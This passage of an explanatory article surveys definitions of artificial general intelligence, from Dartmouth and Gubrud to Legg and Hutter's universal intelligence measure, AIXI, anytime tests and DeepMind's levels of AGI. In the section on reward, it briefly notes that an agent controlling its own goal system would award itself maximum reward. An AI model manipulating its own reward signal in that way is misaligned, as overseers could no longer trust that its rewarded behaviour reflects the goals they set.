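# Artificial general intelligence: definitions, the meaning of generality, and proposals for quantum reasoning

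## The origin of the term and the notions it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine with broad intelligence, as opposed to one that does well at only one or a few tasks. There is little agreement beyond that. A common definition is a system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from this definition in its briefing *AGI* but notes that definitions vary.

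Researchers also disagree on how to test whether a system qualifies. The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, wrote in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026), "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Executives of Nvidia and OpenAI had by then declared that AGI was here without defining it. There are many candidate tests. Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to converse so that a judge cannot tell it from a person. The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. A system could easily pass the first and fail the second, and which result matters depends on how one defines AGI.

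### From the Dartmouth project to company charters

The ambition to build a machine with general intelligence is some forty years older than the term "artificial general intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues in August 1955, proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer on the subject. Their working conjecture was that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, recounts that John McCarthy chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" partly to distinguish his interest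 in reasoning and logical deduction from cybernetics, the already established study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nobody needed to add the word "general" because the plan already covered every feature of intelligence.

The goal was also far too hard to reach in one summer, and over the following decades most researchers turned to specific tasks on which they could show results. By the late 1990s the best-known success was Deep Blue, a computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess.

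The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud was worried about military stability once factories and armies could run without people. He used the term for AI that equals or outdoes the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The last condition matters most, because Gubrud cared about whether the machine could replace a person. He thought such systems would probably be only roughly humanlike and would bypass human equivalence.

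Hardly anyone picked the phrase up, and a second group arrived at it independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells the story against himself, since people often credit him with the coinage. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew that this would annoy people, narrow AI being perfectly real, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but used it, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (*Science News*, in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, dates the term to the mid-20th century. That is right for the goal and for the phrase "artificial intelligence", but neither Gubrud's paper nor Goertzel's account supports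 it for the full term.)

After the term appeared in a book title, its proponents set out to organise a field around it. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said that he and the futurist Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, partly in the hope that a higher profile for the subject would make it easier to raise money for their own research. There he discovered how many AI researchers had AGI projects that they kept quiet about for fear of their reputations. The first full conference met in Memphis in March 2008. The organisers' page, AGI-08 (2008), lists more than 130 attendees and 49 accepted papers out of 66 submissions, so the field was small and its conference was not very selective. The call for papers, which Williams (2007) circulated as *CFP*, described AI as a field that had set out to build thinking machines,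 had retreated to "narrow AI" when that proved too difficult, and could now return to its original goal.

Some AI researchers disliked this description of their work. The Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Joanna Bryson, a researcher at the time and now a professor of ethics and technology, calling the term "a pejorative". It implied that some researchers were pursuing the real goal while others were wasting their time, although some of the supposedly frivolous work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence. She has a point about the history, since the word "narrow" began as a complaint and still carries some of that tone even when a writer means it only as a description.

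Companies then took over the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have also declared it a goal. Asked for a definition, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude that the definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Gubrud and the Dartmouth group had described what a machine could think about or take charge of, whereas OpenAI's charter measures it against paid work.

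### Tasks, environments, benchmarks and harnesses

Claims about AGI use a few technical terms. A *task* is a piece of work with some standard of success, such as adding two numbers, translating a contract or making a pot of coffee. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives observations and rewards from, such as a video game, a web browser or a kitchen. The notions of task and environment overlap, since one can usually restate a task as an environment with a goal in it, but "environment" suits cases where the agent must act many times and see what happens, and where nobody has told it the goal.

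A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. A well-known example is François Chollet's ARC-AGI, from 2019. The system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid changing from one pattern to another, and must work out the rule and use it to complete a new grid. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. The agent enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions in natural language, and must act to discover the goal and how the environment behaves.

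Every benchmark samples some tasks and leaves out nearly all the others, so any verdict about generality is an inference from the sample. The inference is often sound for people, because their abilities tend to come together. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably also read a lease, take notes in a meeting and notice when a client is confused. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with the same score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do. Developers make the inference harder still when they publish one accuracy figure per benchmark without showing which questions the model got right, a practice that José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, criticised in Science News.

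The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a test, and it can determine the result. When the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is used for every company's models. The same model scored 99.9% in a second harness that preserved its reasoning state from one request to the next. A claim about a model's score or abilities is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize warns against reading even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

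### Breadth and level

Two questions about a machine are easy to run together: how many kinds of thing can it do, and how well does it do them? *Generality* is the answer to the first and *performance* the answer to the second. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with two machines that sit at opposite corners. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet people could put almost any question to them and sometimes get a relevant answer. The calculator has a very high level and hardly any breadth; the early language model is broad and weak. (Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that mastering language is precisely what made such models general.)

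A single average hides this. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted tasks, each scored out of 100. The calculator gets 100 on arithmetic and 0 on the rest, for an average of 10, while a weak language model gets 15 on every task and averages 15. If arithmetic instead counts for half of the total, the calculator's average rises to 50 and the language model's stays at 15. The ranking reverses, though neither machine has changed, because it depends on the *task distribution*, which is the set of tasks someone chose and the weight they gave each one in the average.

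The word "general" encourages the confusion. Goertzel liked its echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever explains why people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. If breadth and level rise together in people, calling a person generally intelligent describes both. Machines don't follow this pattern, as the calculator shows, and some psychologists doubt that the g factor corresponds to anything real even in humans. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. He keeps the word as a comparative, to mean that one system can be more general than another.

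Related terms differ in breadth and level of capability. *Narrow AI* is a system that performs well, even extremely well, only on the task or few tasks it was built for. *Human-level AI* is the older phrase for a system about as capable as people across the range of what people do, so it specifies both level and breadth. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and most of the early AGI researchers expected machines to move straight past it. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.

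Usage is often looser than this. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on a future war that Marine Corps University published on its website, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A machine exactly as good as a competent professional in every profession would be AGI by METR's definition but not by the essay's. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Tewari criticises, introduces a third usage by directing US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Read literally, the order would apply the new term even to simple software such as an agency's spam filter.

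### Strong AI and consciousness

"Strong AI" was the other candidate for the name. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections. The first was that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and Deep Blue, though narrow, was not weak at chess. The second, more serious objection was that philosophers already used the phrase differently. John Searle had introduced it to name, and argue against, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and understand things, rather than merely behave as if it did.

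Searle's thesis concerns what a machine is, while nearly every definition of AGI in use concerns what a machine can do or learn. One can therefore accept Searle's argument in full and still expect machines to do all of a lawyer's or an engineer's work one day without understanding any of it. Consciousness is also distinct from AGI. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their application did not strictly require. A mouse, meanwhile, very probably has experiences, but no one proposes it as a human-level general intelligence. Even so, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Those are serious questions, but benchmark scores will not answer them, and showing that a machine is not conscious would not show that it lacks generality.

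### Where definitions part company

Definitions of AGI that leave out minds and superintelligence still differ on whether to judge a system by what it can do or by how well it learns. The Google DeepMind researchers who published a scale of AGI levels in 2023 chose what a system can do and deliberately set aside how it does it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks this is the wrong test. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. A machine with a stored routine for every existing job would meet a definition based on what it can do, but not one based on learning, because it could not learn a new job.

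It is also unsettled which tasks count towards generality. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks, as Mitchell described to Scientific American. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Part of the apparent progress towards AGI therefore comes from removing tasks from the definition. Even the DeepMind scale, which sorts systems into narrow and general, leaves open which tasks to test and how many a system must manage to count as general.

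The meaning of "human" also varies between definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "humans" without qualification. The lowest level of the DeepMind scale compares a system with an unskilled person, while METR, for its own purposes, uses expert-level work, including complex projects that take months. These standards are far apart because most adults cannot do most skilled jobs. A system could beat the average adult at translating Finnish, drafting a patent and reading an X-ray, and still be worse than every translator, patent attorney and radiologist.

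Finally, a comparison between a machine and a person means little unless the tester states what help each had. A model may have a search engine, a calculator, a harness that stores information for it, or other models to work with. People use help too, and a mathematician with a library, a computer and a colleague will do better than the same mathematician without them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society objected to crediting Astra with the whole achievement, since abilities that several systems show together need not belong to any one of them.

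## Success across all computable environments

One way to avoid arguing over which tasks general intelligence should cover is to include all of them. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" to Goertzel, tried this with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who had already worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they distilled from definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They turn this into an equation in which the wide range becomes every environment that a computer could simulate.

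The resulting definition is the broadest of the formal ones. It does not refer to humans, jobs or exams, so in principle it applies to a fly as well as to a language model. It gives each agent a score, but Legg and Hutter do not specify a score at which a machine would become an AGI. The equation could at most determine which of two agents is more intelligent, and much of the argument about it concerns whether it can do so.

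### From the informal definition to a formula

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins. The player guesses each time whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a player who keeps track of the results will find that out. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the reward conveys it. This matters for a definition that has to cover dogs and machines, which may not understand instructions.

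Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success in a single environment by its expected total reward. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages only 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable setting for patience in their definition, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), then lies between 0 and 1.

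The results from different environments must then be combined. They cannot all have equal weight because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent in an unknown environment likewise has many hypotheses that fit everything it has observed so far. If simple environments have more weight, agents that favor simple hypotheses will do better on average.

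Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. A program can also describe an environment, so an environment has a complexity too, K(μ). Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of complexity 1 gets a weight of 1/2, one of complexity 2 gets 1/4, and one of complexity 10 gets about a thousandth. These weights are called *Solomonoff's prior*, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the idea in the 1960s as a general method of prediction.

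The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. In words: take every environment that a program can generate, multiply the agent's expected reward there by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

In a toy example, three environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns 1.0 in the first and 0.1 in each of the others, so it scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5375. A generalist earns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so it scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475. The specialist scores higher because it excels in the simplest environment, which has the most weight, even though its plain average is 0.4 and the generalist's is nearly 0.57.

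### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Real specialists rarely score well on this measure. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess has a tiny weight because a program for it takes many bits, and Deep Blue earns little in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. An agent with a slightly longer memory scores higher again, and so does one that plans two steps ahead, because it will climb a playground slide for no reward in order to slide down for a large one. Most people would expect this order. Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. They allow that a person might not score very high compared with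 some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

*AIXI*, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest score on this scale, and he and Legg derived the measure from it. Suppose an environment is drawn at random, with the weights of Solomonoff's prior as the probabilities, and an agent is placed in it without being told which one it is. (The weights can add up to less than 1; with the leftover probability the agent earns nothing.) The agent's expected reward is exactly Υ. Probability theory prescribes how to maximize this expected reward, and therefore how to get the highest score.

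AIXI begins with Solomonoff's prior. After each observation, it lowers the probability of every environment that made the observation unlikely and raises the others to compensate. If the first observation in the toy example rules out the 1-bit environment and fits the other two equally well, their weights of 1/4 and 1/8 become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. AIXI then considers every course the interaction could take and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It serves as a theoretical standard, since no computer can run it: it needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can compute. Perrier and Bennett (2025), for instance, use AIXI in *Quantum AGI* as their example of a classical agent when they ask how a quantum agent would differ.

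### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the *reference machine* determines the language. This machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. For Kolmogorov complexity itself, the choice matters fairly little. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. If the translator takes 100 bits, the change is negligible next to the length of a trillion-bit string.

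The choice of machine greatly affects the weights because the complexity is in the exponent. A difference of 100 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^100, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Two bits are enough to reverse the ranking in the toy example. Suppose that on another machine the third environment has the 1-bit program and the first has the 3-bit one. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the generalist's rises to 0.0625 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.5125, although the environments and both agents' behavior are unchanged. The pocket calculator and the early language model changed places for the same reason when arithmetic came to count for half of the test.

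Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large, using a construction they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but once the agent deviates, it pays zero reward forever, which they call "hell".

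An AIXI built on that machine starts with almost all of its probability on the hell environment. Doing nothing will never correct this, because the hell environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations until the agent first deviates. Deviating would correct it, but AIXI expects too little reward from that to try. If the hell environment has about 99% of the probability, a deviation is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI keeps doing nothing for as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01.

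An AIXI that is dogmatic about a bad enough policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original machine. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among the virtues of their definition, but Leike and Hutter call the resulting score "entirely subjective".

Solomonoff's method of prediction avoids this problem because a predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent, however, observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would reveal the mistake.

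So far nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for excluding such machines as contrived. Markus Müller tried to identify sensible machines from the lengths of the programs that make one machine imitate another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could require short translators to and from a standard machine, but the standard would still have to be chosen, and the requirement would not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine with the 0.01 threshold needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine and of the policy, and the policy of doing nothing has a short description.

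Another reply is to fix the agent. Leike and Hutter discuss a variant of AIXI that explores more, and whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. To achieve this, it must take actions that it estimates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. This improves the agent but not the measure, whose scores still depend on the reference machine.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes a more direct remedy, which is to leave out all environments below some minimum complexity, since the simplest ones are the most sensitive to the choice of machine. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) object that there is no clear way to set the minimum and that testers need simple environments for subjects of low ability.

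Researchers can still agree on one simple reference machine for everyone to use, which would be workable but would be a convention, like the weights in a benchmark. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, calls the formula a "metadefinition" because the choice of machine can turn it into virtually any measure of performance. Counting every environment therefore still involves choosing which ones matter most, but the choice is hidden in the reference machine.

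### Simplicity, computability and reward

Some critics reject the weighting regardless of which reference machine is used. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object on more practical grounds that the weights fall too fast. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits carry about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who is careless with trivial problems would score badly. However, Legg and Hutter cannot make the weights equal, because an infinite sum needs weights that shrink. Unequal weights are also their answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns uniform averages over all problems.

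Legg and Hutter themselves call uncomputability the main drawback of their definition. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues point out in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) that nobody can calculate an agent's score in practice, because the calculation requires the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is not a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no one can check for every regularity. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular machine is more intelligent than a person.

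Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and class the definition as "Not Feasible". They argue that a machine has finite energy, so if it divides this among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This argument works against a demand for strong performance in every environment, but it is weaker against the formula, because a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table of AIXI's first moves can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a table might be too large for any physical machine, and no general procedure exists for filling it in, so the proof does not show how to build such a system.

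The table would perform without learning anything, like a machine with a stored routine for every job. Legg and Hutter call such a machine intelligent, however inefficient it is inside, because they care only about how well it works. But among agents without a ready-made table, the measure favours fast learners, because an agent misses rewards while it is still learning.

The formula measures success only by reward, but the physical universe does not provide rewards. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that observes the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They include it in the environment for simplicity. The agent must not control the goal system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they liken to a person taking drugs. The cap on total reward also means that most environments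 with short descriptions give most of their reward early, so, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note, agents have to be hasty and collect what they can before it runs out.

### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that people could run in practice on any animal, human or machine. They also wanted it to be an *anytime* test, meaning that the examiner can stop at any point and get a rough score. The score gets more accurate the longer the test runs.

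Hernández-Orallo had already developed a forerunner, the C-test, in the late 1990s. It consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, such as "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m". His innovation was to calculate the difficulty of each series from its complexity. People's results correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But the C-test only requires a subject to work out a pattern, not to act on it, and in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. So Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned to Legg and Hutter's interactive environments and changed whatever prevented their use in a finite test.

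They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable quantity, the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a fixed number of rounds. A short program that takes a year to respond therefore no longer counts as simple. They also replaced the two infinite sums, over environments and over rounds, with a finite sample of environments and a limited number of rounds in each. In the simplest version of the test, the score is the average of the total rewards from the sampled environments.

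A random sample of simple environments would include many that are useless for testing, such as ones that give the same reward whatever the subject does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that at every point there are at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of rounds. A subject may still make a mistake that it can never undo, but its later choices must still affect its reward. Ordinary draughts fails this condition because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. It would pass if a slow defeat earned more points than a quick one. The full version of the test also adapts to the subject, so that less time is spent on environments that are far too easy or too hard.

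The anYnt project put prototype intelligence tests to use. According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, it ran from September 2009 to December 2011, with the ultimate goal of measuring apes, humans and machines in one practical way. In his master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, to see whether the scores would reflect the real difference in intelligence between them. He also proposed refinements, including a better adjustment of complexity and environments with social behaviour. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, produced a test that stayed closer to Legg and Hutter's original formula and approximated it.

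In 2014, Hernández-Orallo described the results of the tests that came out of this work as limited. By then he thought part of the problem was weighting environments by their own complexity, because a very complex environment can be very easy. In an extreme case, an environment with an elaborate structure gives the full reward for any action. He proposed measuring difficulty by the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well, and deciding separately how much each level of difficulty should count. He gives the example of two agents with equal totals, one better at the easy tasks and the other at the hard ones, and writes that which agent is better depends on what the evaluator is interested in.

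## Human-level performance and economically valuable work

Most people who talk about AGI ask whether a machine can do what people do, rather than weighting environments by the length of a program. This avoids the choice of a reference machine and yields claims that an employer or a government can use. But it doesn't specify which people, which of their activities, how dependably the machine must perform them, or at what price.

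### The employment test and the coffee test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the most literal version in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his *employment test*, under which AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His examples, from an American job-listing service, include computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counselor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all these jobs, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

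Nilsson wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each built for one job, could together pass the employment test. Passing would show how far automation had gone without showing how general any one machine was.

The coffee test demands much less. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, traces it to a 2007 magazine piece in which Steve Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build a robot able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The unfamiliar house makes the task hard because the robot has to find the cups and work out how to use a coffee machine it has never seen. But as Foresight Institute points out, the housekeeping cleaner on Nilsson's list has to do this and more. A robot built only to make coffee might also pass the test.

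Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tried to avoid this problem by requiring a variety of tasks. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions, records his proposal that a single system should succeed at three or more of five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A system could pass with the film, the program and the proofs without being able to cook. With the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus has also proposed a set of ten tasks with a pass mark of eight, which the AGI Society lists among the tests relevant to GPT-6 Astra. Failing a test of this kind is good evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing shows only that it can do tasks on the list.

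### Paid work or every cognitive ability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI, without listing specific jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's employment test because the machine must outperform people. A machine that did every job acceptably, but none better than people, would score 100% on Nilsson's test and fail the charter's definition. The charter is also looser, because it covers only most valuable work. A sufficiently autonomous machine that outperformed people at 60% of that work would meet the definition even if it did the rest very badly.

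Economic value at least gives researchers something to measure. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) count this in the charter's favour in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, but they doubt that prices capture everything people mean by intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear market value. Parents who look after their own children do skilled work for no pay, so on a strict reading a machine's ability to do that work would not count. They also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, when a capable machine might stay out of use for legal or social reasons.

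Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI without reference to the economy. In an interview with Big Technology in early 2026, he said that an AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, and he stressed the word "all". A system that lacked one of these abilities would not qualify, whereas under the charter's definition a system could fail at nearly half of valuable work and still qualify. Hassabis's definition is also stricter than his colleague Shane Legg's older one, which requires only the cognitive tasks that people can *typically* do. Most people can't compose a fugue, so an AGI wouldn't have to under Legg's definition, but it probably would under Hassabis's because some people can.

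### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The researchers judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so they don't require it to be conscious or to resemble the brain. They also require performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

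The third principle does not require physical tasks but does require *metacognitive* ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The fourth requires only a demonstration of what the system can do, not its deployment. The fifth is that testers should choose tasks that people value in real life, even when a quiz would be easier to mark. Finally, Morris and colleagues want a series of levels instead of a single threshold, like the levels used for self-driving cars.

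The resulting grid has rows for performance and columns for generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Human standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online crowds of human workers |
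| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
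| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things, so it counted as an Emerging AGI. (The pocket calculator is at Level 0 despite its superhuman arithmetic, because that row is for things that are not AI at all.)

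Morris and colleagues also place other definitions of AGI on the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's is at Emerging, Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional, so two people who use the term can mean systems three levels apart.

The grid has no list of tasks and no pass mark. A Competent AGI must reach the median of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks, but when Morris and colleagues discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. A system that reached that median on 60% of tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. Morris and colleagues leave the number open and propose no benchmark, saying only that a future one should keep adding new tasks. Nobody can yet use the grid, therefore, to settle a dispute over a particular system.

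### Generality in degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to having only two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees and that anyone forecasting an agent's impact needs to know how general it is. They propose six grades. G.0 is the absence of any ability. A G.1 agent has mastered one task, as AlphaGo has mastered Go, but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games or the various parts of driving. A G.3 agent works across domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

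The objection holds for the columns, which leave out intermediate degrees of generality, but less so for the definition behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and a range can be wider or narrower. They also say that physical skills would increase a system's generality.

The graded scale separates a Waymo car (G.2) from AlphaGo (G.1), which the grid would treat as equally narrow. It is less helpful near the top. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give G.3 to both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, although Claude could also operate a computer. An agent needs a majority of domains to move from G.3 to G.4, so its grade depends on how domains are counted. A machine that is good at law covers one domain if law is counted as a whole, but four if tax, patents, divorce and shipping are counted separately.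 The scale also has no fixed standard of performance, since a G.1 agent must "master" its task while a G.3 agent need only "operate successfully".

### Which humans and which tasks

A system's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Above the Emerging level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, ten of them doctors, and a diagnostic system outperforms all 990 laypeople and four of the doctors. The system outperforms 99.4% of the town's adults, which would make it Exceptional if everyone counted. Among the doctors, it is at the 40th percentile, which is below the Competent level.

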